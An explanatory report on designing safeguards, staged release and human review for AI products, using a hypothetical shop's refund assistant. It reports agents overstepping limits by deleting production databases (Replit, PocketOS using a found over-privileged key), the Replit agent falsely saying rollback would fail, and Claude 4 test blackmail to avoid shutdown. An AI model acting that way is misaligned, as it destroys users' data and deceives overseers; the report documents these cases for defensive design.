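# Building safety and reliability into AI products: safeguards, staged release, human review and responsibility for decisions

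## What it means to treat safety as part of the product

An AI product is software that relies on an AI model for some of its work, such as a chatbot on a bank's website or a program that summarises medical notes. Usually, a developer makes the model or the system, and a deployer uses it with customers, staff or the public. Sometimes one company does both. In either case, someone has to keep the product's failures rare and minor, and take responsibility for those that happen.

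A safeguard is any part of a product that prevents, limits, detects or reverses harm. Some argue that a team should design safeguards along with the rest of the product and give them owners, tests and a budget. More commonly, teams build first, inspect the result shortly before launch, and add a filter once something has gone wrong.

### An assistant for an online shop

In a hypothetical example, an online shop handles 200,000 customer conversations a day and wants an AI assistant to take them on in three stages. In the first, the assistant only answers general questions, such as how long delivery takes. In the second, it also drafts replies to individual complaints, and an employee reads each draft before it goes out. In the third, it issues refunds itself.

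Once the assistant can issue refunds, it becomes an agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running commands, as well as producing text. Its autonomy level also rises. This is how much a product may do without a person's approval, from suggesting to acting alone. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes five levels by the role that remains for the user. A user who is a "collaborator" can edit the agent's work and take over at any point. The agent contacts an "approver" only when it fails, meets a high-risk situation or needs consent. An "observer" can read activity logs but can intervene only with an emergency off switch.

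The shop's plan handles messages differently depending on their subject, instead of moving steadily up that ladder. A general answer about delivery goes straight to the customer, while a draft about a broken kettle waits for human review, in which a person checks the model's output or proposed action and can change or stop it. The shop accepts unreviewed answers about delivery because a wrong estimate usually does little harm. Even so, if the assistant goes wrong in one conversation out of a thousand, that makes 200 a day. Most will be trivial, but some will be incidents, events in which an AI product caused harm or came close to it.

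### Safety as infrastructure

Here, "infrastructure" means the permissions, logs, tests and off switches that every feature relies on. The shop's permission system determines which customer records the assistant can read and whether it can handle payments. The log records each conversation and action. An off switch lets the staff on duty stop refunds while the assistant keeps answering general questions. When the shop reaches the refund stage, its engineers set a limit in a permission system that has already run for months, instead of building one in the week of the launch.

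Google has long done something similar with ordinary software. Its launch checklist once had long passages on limiting the rate of requests to a new service. According to Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*, a single line telling teams to use an existing shared system could replace them. A spending limit inside the payment system is also harder to sidestep than a checklist. According to the same chapter, engineers sidestep any process they find too burdensome, especially when they are already late.

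A check before launch covers only the version tested, so it offers no protection if someone edits the assistant's instructions the following week. A filter that scans finished answers can miss a wrong action, such as a refund to the wrong person, when the text that comes with it is polite. Both are worth having, but they work best when permissions and logs are already in place.

### Safety and reliability

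Safety means avoiding harm, and reliability means doing the task consistently. People often confuse the two, and this has caused problems in engineering. Leveson (2013), in *An Introduction to System Safety*, defines the reliability of a component as the probability that it will behave as specified over time and under given conditions. She argues that safety is a property only of the whole system in its setting. Her example is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that NASA lost even though each component worked as specified. The problem was the interaction between the sensors on the landing legs and the software that shut down the descent engines.

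A product can therefore be reliable and unsafe. Suppose the shop's assistant reliably refunds anyone who supplies a valid order number, because its specification doesn't require it to check who is asking. It will pass every test of that specification and still refund thieves. A column in Communications of the ACM attributes nearly all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements of this sort, which testing against the requirements cannot expose.

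The reverse case is an assistant that has no access to payments or personal data and hands a conversation to staff whenever it has difficulty. If it hands over four in ten conversations, and the kind it hands over changes from day to day, it is unreliable and a nuisance, but it harms almost nobody. Leveson notes that safety and reliability can even conflict, since shutting a system down is sometimes the right way to prevent an accident.

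Consistency also differs from correctness. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran agents on each task five times and scored how closely the outcomes agreed. An agent that succeeds in a share *p* of its runs on a task gets a consistency score of (2*p* − 1)². Five successes out of five score 1, but four out of five score only 0.36. Five failures also score 1, because the user at least knows what to expect. The researchers use "reliability" more broadly than this report does, counting safety as one of its four dimensions along with consistency, robustness and predictability. But they leave safety out of the overall score, because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the remaining 1%.

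### How AI products differ from ordinary software

Engineers generally expect the same program in the same state to turn the same input into the same result. Large language models, the text-producing models behind most chatbots, break that expectation. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) explain in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* that even under settings meant to remove all chance, small numerical effects and the way a server groups requests into batches can change the output. They do not try to eliminate this variation. They point out that a difference between two runs may have no effect while the output remains a proposal, but it starts to matter once the output influences a later action. For example, two differently worded drafts about a broken kettle are both fine if a clerk reads them, but two different refund amounts for the same kettle are a problem.

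Failures are also harder to see. When ordinary software fails, it often crashes or returns an error, which monitoring tools can detect. A language model can fail by producing a well-written but false paragraph, which may look normal to a monitoring system. For example, Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares, a case that *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites among recent AI failures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that users trust incorrect outputs because the wording is fluent and confident. This contributes to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows that it is wrong.

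Then there is the matter of change. A deployer can alter a product's behaviour without touching the model, and can do so by accident. In March and April 2026 users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes:

- On March 4 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, to cut delays.
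- On March 26 it shipped a change that should have cleared old reasoning once from sessions left idle for over an hour. A bug repeated the clearing at every later turn, and the agent became forgetful.
- On April 16 it added a line limiting the length of answers to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a product sends to the model.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and the staff's own use of the product. Anthropic released the line in the prompt after weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. It found a 3% drop on one evaluation only when it ran a broader set of tests during its investigation. Pan and colleagues conclude that evidence about an AI system holds for the exact configuration that produced it. When a team changes a prompt, a model or a tool, it has to retest whatever the change affects. This is perhaps the best practical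 argument for continuing to test after launch, since the results of a single pre-launch inspection would have become out of date three times in seven weeks.

### Where the approach comes from

The oldest source of the idea that safety is part of the product is system safety engineering, which came out of the American missile programmes. In the 1950s each engineer on the Atlas and Titan missiles was responsible for the reliability of his own component, and nobody was responsible for the safety of the whole system. Within eighteen months of entering service, four of the 71 Atlas F missiles had blown up in their silos during testing. Leveson writes that the air force had usually blamed accidents on pilots, which it could not do with unmanned missiles. Investigators traced many of the losses to design, operations and management. The Minuteman missile then became the first weapon with a formal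 system safety programme in its contract, and NASA built up its own programme after the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967. The discipline's main lesson is that safety work should start early. By Leveson's account, engineers make 70 to 90 percent of the design decisions that affect safety during the concept, requirements and architecture stages, so protection added later usually costs more and is less effective.

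Web companies came to gradual release in a different way. They ran their products on their own servers and could change them at will, and Google sometimes made as many as 70 launches a week. Its engineers began installing a new version on a few machines and watching it before installing it on more. They called those machines canaries, after the birds that miners carried to detect gas. In an AI product, the canary is the small share of real traffic that gets a new version first, so that the team can find faults before they reach most users. Google's *Canarying Releases* rightly includes evaluating the change in its definition, because releasing a version gradually without evaluating it only slows the launch. If the canary shows a fault, the team returns users to the earlier version, which is called a rollback. According to *Canary Release* (2014), the social network IMVU pioneered automatic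 rollbacks, triggered when business figures fell by a statistically significant amount.

Several neighbouring terms come from the same practice or have grown up around it:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Staged release, or progressive rollout | Giving a new version or feature to more users, or more freedom to act, in steps with a check at each |
| Offline evaluation | Testing a version on stored or simulated cases before real users meet it |
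| Shadow mode | Running a new version on real inputs without letting its outputs reach anyone or take effect |
| Launch gate | A decision point that halts the release unless the version meets set conditions |
| A/B test | Giving two versions to randomly chosen groups of users and comparing the results |

An A/B test and a canary release use much the same machinery for different purposes. Teams run an A/B test to learn which of two versions works better, and it may need days of data. Web engineers want a canary to reveal a fault within minutes or hours.

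The phrase "safety by design" comes from the regulation of online services. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, began developing its principles in 2018 to stop companies from adding protections only after users had been harmed. eSafety's *Safety by Design* (2019) tells companies to make named people or teams accountable for user safety and to evaluate every feature for risk before release. Vykhrest (2025), in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, applies the lesson to AI and calls retrofitting "exponentially costlier" than building safety in. She has fifteen years of experience in the field, including time at TikTok, but gives no figures, so Leveson's more modest "usually" seems the safer wording. The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) acknowledges that the approach is difficult for young companies focused on growth, where safety competes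 with everything else for money and staff.

Staged release reached AI models in 2019 with OpenAI's language model GPT-2. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write fake news or impersonate others, so it first published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, came out nine months after the first. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI used the time to study risks with four outside organisations, and reports minimal evidence of misuse. The caution may have worked, or the danger may have been small all along. Meanwhile, outsiders had replicated the model and one group had published a similar one. A later attempt by Stability AI went worse. *The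 Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts how the company began by offering its image model Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service in 2022, and the model's weights leaked 12 days later. The shop is better placed because it can send every conversation back to the old version, while a company cannot recall a model that others have copied.

### Three claims and their strongest objections

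**Safeguards belong in the product from the start.** Howell (2026), in *Is “Safety by Design” Ever Feasible in an Uncertain World?*, objects that the makers of anything new cannot know its harms in advance and discover them along with the users. The first playgrounds, for example, had no safety matting. She is writing about Australia's minimum age for social media accounts, but the point applies to AI products too. The objection is strongest against safeguards that target one particular harm, such as a filter for a known fraud. It is weaker against a daily cap on refunds, which limits the loss even from tricks that nobody at the shop has thought of. Leveson's definition of system safety includes both preventing foreseeable accidents and minimising the effects of unforeseen ones.

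**Releasing low-risk features first earns trust.** The aim should be calibrated trust, which means relying on a product as much as its reliability warrants. But success on easy tasks may not carry over to harder or merely different ones. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) attributes this to AI systems lacking abilities that underlie human performance, such as monitoring one's own thinking, and concludes that human intuitions about how AI behaviour generalises from task to task are "dramatically off the mark". Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on simulated airline customer service. The newest models broke far fewer rules than the older ones, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common kind of violation. If a shop's AI system answered questions about delivery times correctly for a year, that would be poor evidence that it would get refund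 amounts right. It would be better evidence about the logs, the off switch and the staff who use them, since these stay in place when the task changes.

**People must remain accountable for certain automated decisions.** Accountability is the duty to explain a decision, correct it and bear its consequences. Companies often try to meet this duty by having a person review the decision, but that person may add little. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. The combinations did about half a standard deviation better than people alone. In experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combinations did about a third of a standard deviation worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Reviewers also pay less attention when asked to approve many routine actions, a problem called approval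 fatigue.

These averages cover many kinds of joint work and may not apply to a clerk who can veto refunds. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI divided the task, though they caution that this doesn't show the division caused the improvement. The objection weakens the case for human review as a way to catch errors more than it weakens the case for accountability. If the assistant wrongly refuses a refund, the shop owes the customer an explanation and the money, whether or not a clerk reviewed the case first.

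## Building safeguards before the first release

A team can choose its safeguards before anyone writes a prompt, starting with a list of possible harms. At the shop, the people who handle complaints, payments and fraud would work with the engineers to list the ways the assistant could hurt somebody. For each one, they would note who would lose, how far the damage could spread before anyone noticed, and whether the shop could undo it. They could also estimate how likely each harm is, but these estimates will mostly be guesses for a product with no users, so it makes sense to give more weight to the size of the loss and the chance of undoing it.

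For the refund tool, the list might begin like this:

| Harm | Who loses | How far it could spread unnoticed | Can the shop undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief with an order number gets the refund | The customer, then the shop | Thousands of orders, if the trick gets around | Rarely, once the money has left |
| The tool pays the same refund twice | The shop | Every refund during a network fault | Partly |
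| A reply contains another customer's address | That other customer | One conversation at a time | No |
| The assistant refuses a valid refund | The customer | Every similar case until someone complains | Yes, by paying late and apologising |

From this list the team picks the outcomes that must never occur. At the shop these might be a refund to any account other than the one that paid, a refund larger than the price of the order, and the disclosure of one customer's data to another. Software can check for each of these, but a payment system can't enforce a general aim such as treating customers fairly. This second list should be short, because every entry needs a hard block, and hard blocks also get in the way of honest customers. Refusing a valid refund is bad, but it doesn't belong on the list because it will sometimes happen and the shop can correct it.

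### Choosing safeguards in order of strength

For each harm, the team then looks for the strongest safeguard that leaves the product useful. From strongest to weakest, the options are:

1. **Remove the ability.** The refund tool has no field for a destination account, so money can only go back to the card that paid.
2. **Limit it.** The payment system rejects any refund above a set amount.
3. **Make it reversible.** Refunds wait for two hours before the money leaves, and staff can cancel them.
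4. **Detect misuse.** An alarm goes off when refunds in an hour reach twice the usual number.
5. **Instruct the model.** The system prompt tells the assistant to refund only damaged or missing goods.

The ranking depends on how many things have to go right for each safeguard to work. If the tool has no field for a bank account, a customer can't persuade the model to use it to transfer money to one. An instruction works only if, in every conversation, it is still in the model's context and the model interprets it as the team intended and follows it.

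Each of those conditions can fail. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes how an agent called OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to a safety director at Meta, who had told it to wait for her approval. By her account, the agent had summarised its conversation history to save space, and the summary left out her instruction. In another case in the paper, an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol got a folder's location wrong and deleted the user's home directory. A stricter instruction would probably not have prevented this, because the agent was mistaken about where the files were, not about what the user wanted.

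Instructions are still necessary for anything that needs judgement. For example, no payment rule can decide whether a photograph shows a broken kettle or a dirty one. But it is a mistake to rely on an instruction for something that code could enforce.

Removing an ability also has drawbacks. If a refund tool can pay only the original card, a clerk has to handle refunds for customers whose cards have expired. A shop can easily accept this, because such customers are few and thieves would keep trying to exploit a field that accepted any account.

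### How the main parts work

Least privilege means giving each program only the access its task requires. The assistant connects to the payment system with a credential, a digital key, and the payment system checks what that key permits. At the question-answering stage, the key gives access only to the help pages. At the refund stage, it also lets the assistant look up orders and request refunds, but only for the customer who has logged in. The customer's identity should come from the login, not the conversation. Otherwise anyone could type another person's name, and the model would have to determine whether the claim was true.

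Nubank, a bank with over 100 million customers, recommends building these data and action layers before writing the prompts. Its tools return only the fields that the model needs, mainly because irrelevant details can distract it (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026, *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*). At the shop, this would also help protect privacy, because an assistant that never receives a customer's full card number can't repeat it.

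Test and live data should sit in separate databases with separate keys. Developers try out the assistant on invented customers and a dummy payment system. If the same key opens both databases, one wrong setting can cause a test to make a real payment, even with a "test" label in place.

A retry can also repeat an action that already succeeded. Suppose the assistant requests a £30 refund and the payment system pays it, but the confirmation gets lost. The model gets an error and tries again, and the customer receives £60. Engineers prevent this by making the action idempotent, so that repeating it has no further effect. The tool's code attaches a key built from the order and the item, and the payment system stores that key with the result. If the same key arrives again, the system returns the stored result without paying again. Gupta and colleagues call idempotency critical because language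 models may repeat a call after a temporary failure or an ambiguous answer. The code has to build the key because, if the model made up a new one for each attempt, the payment system would treat the retry as a second refund.

In a dry run, the tool reports what it would do without doing it. For a refund, this preview shows the amount, the card and how much of the order's price would remain. Developers use dry runs in testing, and the shop can keep using them afterwards. The shop's code compares the preview with the limits and executes the refund only if everything still matches. If a clerk has to approve the refund, the prompt can show the same preview.

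An audit log records every tool call, with its inputs, outputs and errors, and the version of the model and prompt that produced it. The assistant has no permission to edit existing entries. Since the log will contain personal data, Nubank masks sensitive fields, restricts access and sets dates for deletion. A narrow tool with named fields for order, item and amount leaves a much clearer record than general access to the database. *Holding Agents Accountable* points out that if OpenClaw had deleted the emails through a general command line, the paper's proposed check could have flagged an unapproved command but not the emails it removed.

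The off switch belongs in the permission system, outside the model, so that it works whatever the model is doing. At the shop, it cancels the assistant's refund key and freezes payments that haven't gone out yet. Customers will still want refunds, so the shop needs a fallback. If 2,000 people a day ask for refunds and the clerks can handle 400, sending everyone to the clerks would overwhelm them. A more realistic fallback is to accept each request, give the customer a reference number and promise a decision within a few days. Staff should test the switch before launch, including at night, when fewer people know where it is.

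### The limits in numbers

Suppose the shop expects 2,000 refunds a day at an average of £25, or £50,000 a day. It caps a single refund at £60, each hour's total at £6,000 and each day's total at £75,000. If a trick for getting false refunds then spreads on social media, the tool pays out at most £6,000 in an hour and £75,000 in a day, even if nobody notices. Without the caps, the loss would depend on how many people tried the trick.

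The two-hour hold protects the shop from losses better than either cap. If the alarm sounds within an hour and somebody presses the switch within the next hour, the shop loses nothing, because none of the false refunds has gone out yet. Card refunds often take days to arrive anyway, so few honest customers would mind the delay.

These safeguards have gaps. When a faulty batch of kettles goes out, honest customers will hit the daily cap, and refund requests above it have to go to the clerks. Caps also don't help a customer whose valid refund the assistant refuses. These customers need a way to appeal, and someone needs to read a sample of the refusals regularly. A team that thinks only about refunds paid out could easily miss this problem, since wrongful refusals make the payment figures look better.

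### The Replit deletion

All of this takes time, and a company in a hurry might prefer to add protections as problems appear. Something like this happened in July 2025 at Replit, whose AI agent builds and runs software for users. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using the agent in a 12-day experiment. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change, and repeated the instruction several times. The agent still deleted his production database, which held the application's live data. The losses included 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company records, according to the AI Incident Database, as cited in *SNARE* (2026).

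The agent then falsely told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) credits the platform's rollback with restoring the data, while Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered it manually. On either account, someone who believed the agent would have given up on data that still existed. This is a good reason to base recovery on logs and backups rather than on the agent's description of them.

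Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it "should never be possible". By then the company had begun to separate development databases from production ones automatically. According to The Stack, it was also working on staging environments, which are realistic copies used to test changes. Fortune listed improvements to rollback and a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking live code. Tom's Hardware reported that code freezes would be enforced in future, and NDTV reported that Replit would refund Lemkin and had promised a postmortem.

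These measures rank among the stronger safeguards. Separate databases and the planning mode remove an ability, better rollback makes damage reversible, and an enforced freeze turns an instruction into a limit. Keeping test and live data apart was ordinary practice in software long before AI agents, so it should have been in place from the start.

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* describes two later cases that went much the same way. In February 2026, a coding agent working for DataTalks.Club ran a command that tears down servers, using an outdated record of what was in use. It deleted the production database and its automatic backups. In April, an agent at the company PocketOS ran into a login problem during a test task. It found a key with excessive permissions in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume that held both the live database and the backups. In all three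 incidents, the instructions failed, and the data survived because of a layer the agent couldn't reach. After the PocketOS deletion, the hosting provider changed its system to delay deletions.

Three famous cases can't show how often such incidents happen, and cases with a dramatic recovery probably get more attention than quiet losses. But the pattern fits a larger collection, *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which gathers 487 public records from 2022 to 2026. It treats agent failures as failures of whole systems, in which a model's behaviour combines with credentials, tool access, untrusted content and delegated authority. A team decides most of these other factors, even though it can't fully control the model's behaviour.

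### Do faults cost more to fix late?

Replit's response also somewhat weakens the case for building safeguards early, because this protection apparently wasn't prohibitively difficult to add late. Lemkin posted about the deletion on July 18, and by July 20 the company was already rolling out separate databases.

Software engineers have long favored building safeguards before the first release, usually because a mistake in the requirements costs far more to fix once the product is running and so much else depends on it. The software engineer Barry Boehm reported this effect in 1976, and his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* contains a famous chart of it. In the chart, the cost for large projects rises about a hundredfold before the code reaches the customer.

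Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, looked for evidence that software issues become harder to resolve the longer they are left. They found that nearly every citation led back to Boehm's book or his related work. One later report listed nine supporting studies, but only one used data from real projects, and some of the others were fictitious examples. Yet the professional engineers the researchers surveyed agreed with this claim more strongly than with any of the ten other software "laws" on the list.

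The researchers then tested it on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, in which developers had logged each defect, when it arose, when they removed it and how long that took. Mistakes in the requirements took a median of 13 minutes to fix when the team caught them in a review of the requirements, 33 minutes in integration testing and 24 minutes in system testing. These differences were not statistically significant. Late fixes took significantly longer in only one comparison, where they took three times as long. Some older figures also show a small difference. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, certain non-critical defects took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late.

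This is strong evidence against a universal law, but its scope is limited. The median team had six people, and all the projects used a disciplined method designed to catch defects early. The data also exclude repairs made after delivery. At industry workshops, participants from Toshiba and IBM reported ratios of 137 and 117 to one for defects that large projects fixed after delivery, but they supplied no raw data to check. Menzies and colleagues also acknowledge that the effect may hold for a system's basic architecture, where an early mistake can be too expensive to reverse.

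Building safeguards before launch can save money even if adding them later would cost no more, because a fault can keep causing losses until it is fixed. An engineer might need 20 minutes to stop the shop's tool from paying refunds twice, whether before launch or six months later. But if the engineer fixes it six months after launch, the shop will have been paying double refunds all that time.

Adding some safeguards after release leaves permanent gaps or means reworking existing tools. If the shop starts logging in June, it will have no record of what the assistant told customers in May. Identity checks require every tool to pass along the customer's login, so adding them to 15 existing tools means changing all 15. A new line in the system prompt takes minutes to write at any time, although the team must still retest the assistant.

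### Safety in the training data

Developers also have to decide when in training to build safeguards into the model itself. A language model first learns from an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. In post-training, the developer teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Most safety work has happened in post-training, but several groups have recently tried to build safety into the pretraining text.

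In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of the same web data. They then gave every model ordinary safety training, which left compliance with harmful requests close to zero. Further training on school mathematics, though harmless in itself, undid much of this effect in the model first trained on raw data, which then complied with harmful requests 38.8% of the time.

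Removing everything harmful from the data raised the rate to 43.8%. The researchers think a model that has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. Rewriting harmful pages with an explanation of the danger brought the rate down to 33.6%. Adding examples of refusals cut it to 25.1%, and adding texts about why the material was harmful cut it to 20.0%. Finally, the team tagged harmful passages and steered the model away from text likely to produce the tag, which brought the rate to 8.4%.

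This favours an early start, but the earliest possible start isn't always best. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared models that began the same measures at the outset, after 20% of pretraining or after 60% with a model that never used them and saw only safe text. Under ordinary text generation, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest straight after pretraining, and the one trained only on safe text was the least safe. The tag-based steering worked best when the tags had been there from the beginning.

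In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied what models learn from text about AI. They gave models with 6.9 billion parameters thousands of short scenarios with a choice between a good action and a tempting bad one. The ordinary model chose badly 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI reduced this to 31%, and adding synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well, about 1% of the text, reduced it to 9%. An advantage remained after post-training. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of training gave most of the benefit. After post-training, the model trained this way chose badly 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that received the documents throughout training. The extra data lowered scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points. The scenarios were simple, and the models were far smaller than the leading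 ones.

Timing may matter even less if safety can move between models. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the safety-pretrained model from Maini's group as a teacher for an ordinary model. The ordinary model wrote answers to safety prompts, and the teacher corrected its predictions word by word. After later training on mathematics, the share of attacks that succeeded against the student rose by 5 percentage points, compared with 11.6 for a model with post-training alone. The student also scored 48% on general tests, while the teacher scored only 27%. The teacher's score is lower than one would expect from *Safety Pretraining*, which reported performance comparable to ordinary models on standard benchmarks.

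It is not yet clear how long such effects last. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) compared two versions of a model, one of which had received extra training on alignment documents between pretraining and post-training. That version's good behaviour held up better under later harmless training, but it still eroded. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews studies with mixed results, in which some effects survived reinforcement learning and others faded when developers trained a model to reason. For now, it seems sensible to work on safety both before and during post-training. The developer described in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) filters its pretraining data and also trains for safety afterwards.

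The work on erosion matters to the shop even though it can't pretrain a model. If the shop fine-tunes a model on its old support conversations, it may weaken the model's refusals without including any harmful examples, so it would have to rerun its safety tests afterwards.

### Training to the test

A team that finds a failure before launch will naturally fix it, but *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can mislead. Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models sometimes did terrible things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers now attribute this mainly to a gap in the safety training, nearly all of which was chat, while the tests had the model using tools. The shop's assistant will make the same change from chat to tools when it moves from answering questions to paying refunds.

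The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in situations like those in the test. The rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When they rewrote the examples so that the AI also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set brought it to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, so the test results greatly overstated how much the model had improved.

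In another dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice, so the AI itself is never tempted. Training on three million tokens (word fragments) of this data matched the result from about 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and the resulting model also did best in the audits. The released models fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on test-like cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such cases.

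These are one company's results on its own models, and the researchers don't fully understand why the advice worked so well. Still, the warning applies to prompts as much as to training. Suppose a tester gets an undeserved refund by posing as a lawyer, and the team adds a line telling the assistant to ignore legal threats. The assistant will now pass that test, but it may still give a refund to a customer who poses as a bank. The team learns more if it sets aside some test cases that nobody uses to make fixes. A cap on refunds would limit the loss in both cases.

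### Harms that no review foresees

Howell's objection was that the makers of something new discover its harms along with the users. Atlassian, whose software many companies use to manage technical outages, is a good example. A designer there describes the company's first AI feature for analysing incidents, which "looked solid on paper". It took in the details of an outage and returned a likely cause with evidence. Engineers distrusted it almost at once because, although it wasn't often wrong, they couldn't tell when it might be. A design review might have predicted this but didn't. The team changed the feature to state its plan before producing an answer, work in stages and show when its confidence was low.

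Another argument for waiting to add safeguards is that those aimed at imagined harms take time to build and can block honest customers. They also tend to stay in place, because nobody wants to be blamed for removing a protection shortly before it is needed. A company that delays its release for three months to build filters against attacks that never come also waits three months longer to learn which attacks do happen.

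Both arguments apply to filters and wording, and often to screen design. But a delay on deletions, like the daily cap on refunds, works even if nobody has predicted what would cause the problem. At PocketOS, a delay would have saved the data however the agent reached it. Learning from real use also requires some safeguards to be in place already. Without logs, a team can't see what went wrong, and without limits, a mistake may do a great deal of damage before the team learns from it. Despite the surprises, the Atlassian designer concludes that review checkpoints and deliberate pauses "are not safeguards added at the end".

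### What must exist on the first day

A safeguard has to be in place from the start if the shop could lose something it can't get back the first time something fails without it. The refund protections can wait while the assistant only answers questions, as long as they are in place before it handles any money.

| Before the first answer to a customer | Before the first refund | Once real use has shown the need |
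|---|---|---|
| A log of every reply and tool call that the assistant can't edit | Payment only to the original card, never above the price paid | Filters for particular tricks |
| Customer identity taken from the login | Caps per refund, per hour and per day | Finer adjustment of caps and alarms |
| Separate test and live data | Protection against double payment, and a two-hour hold | Tone and phrasing of replies |
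| An off switch and a fallback that staff have tried | A dry run before each payment, and a way to appeal a refusal | Better previews and explanations for clerks |

Everything in the last column needs an owner and a date or event that triggers a review. For example, the caps could be reviewed after the first 5,000 refunds. Otherwise, the team will probably not return to these items until something goes wrong. Replit, for instance, separated its databases only after an incident.

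## Choosing the first features and how much they may do alone

Once these safeguards are in place, the shop has to decide what to release first. Customers want the assistant to answer questions, issue refunds, change delivery addresses and close accounts, and the engineers could probably build all of this within a few months. The shop should base the order more on what happens when each feature fails than on how well it works.

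A team can rank features by how severe the harm would be, whether it could undo that harm, how easily somebody would notice the error, and how many people the feature reaches. For the shop, the ranking might look like this, from the safest feature to the riskiest:

| Feature | Typical serious harm | Can the shop undo it? | Who notices the error? | Uses per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering general questions | A customer plans around a wrong delivery date | Usually | The customer, days later | 120,000 |
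| Drafting replies to complaints | A reply contains another customer's address | No | The clerk, before sending it | 3,000 |
| Issuing refunds | Money goes to someone with no right to it | About half the time | Often nobody | 5,000 |
| Changing delivery addresses | A parcel goes to a thief | Only until the van leaves | The customer, when nothing arrives | 1,500 |
| Closing accounts | A regular customer loses store credit and leaves | Rarely | The customer, at the next login | 50 |

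It makes sense to sort features by severity and reversibility first, then use the other columns to choose among those that remain. If a team instead scored each column from one to five and added up the scores, a small number of users could offset a severe harm, and closing accounts would look fairly safe because it happens only 50 times a day. A team can always reduce the number of people exposed by releasing a feature to fewer of them, but this usually doesn't make the harm itself any milder.

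Teams easily forget to consider how they will detect errors. A customer whose refund is too small will complain, but one who gets twice the right amount probably won't, so complaints reveal only some of the errors. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed teams whose agents were already in use and found that how quickly teams learn of errors differs greatly between industries. A team quickly learns whether a coding agent's work compiles and passes its tests. A team whose agent handled insurance approvals learned of mistakes only later, through consequences such as financial losses or patients waiting for approval.

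### Putting a price on errors

With rough numbers for each feature, the shop can compare them in money:

**expected daily loss = actions per day × error rate × loss per error × share not recovered**

Suppose that on a busy day in December the shop pays more than the 2,000 refunds a day it planned for. The refunds are smaller than planned, and the shop has raised its daily cap to match the higher number. The assistant gets 1% of refunds and 1% of account closures wrong. A wrong refund costs £20, and the shop gets half of that back. A wrong closure costs £2,000 in store credit and future orders, and the shop recovers only a tenth of that.

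- Refunds: 5,000 × 0.01 × £20 × 0.5 = **£500 a day**
- Account closures: 50 × 0.01 × £2,000 × 0.9 = **£900 a day**

The assistant makes 50 wrong refunds a day and wrongly closes one account every two days. The closures cost nearly twice as much in total, but a team that ranked errors by count would work on the refunds first.

The formula also helps the shop find the cheapest improvement. Suppose the tool suspends an account for 30 days instead of closing it, and the shop can then recover nine-tenths of the loss from a mistake. The expected loss falls from £900 to £100 a day. To get the same result from a more accurate model, the engineers would have to cut its error rate from 1% to about 0.1%.

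A loss of £500 a day may still be worth accepting. If a clerk needs two minutes for each refund, 5,000 refunds a day take about 167 hours of work, and clerks make mistakes too. The comparison is fair only if the shop counts customers' losses, such as wrongly refused refunds, as well as its own.

### Where the average misleads

Suppose the shop also wants a tool that refunds everyone who bought a recalled product. It runs once a day at most, and the engineers guess that it will pick the wrong list of customers once in 10,000 runs, at a cost of £3 million that the shop can't recover. The expected loss is 1 × 0.0001 × £3,000,000 × 1, or £300 a day, which makes this the safest of the three tools by the formula. But the £300 is an average. In most years the shop will lose nothing, and each year it has about a 3.6% chance of losing £3 million at once, which might put it out of business.

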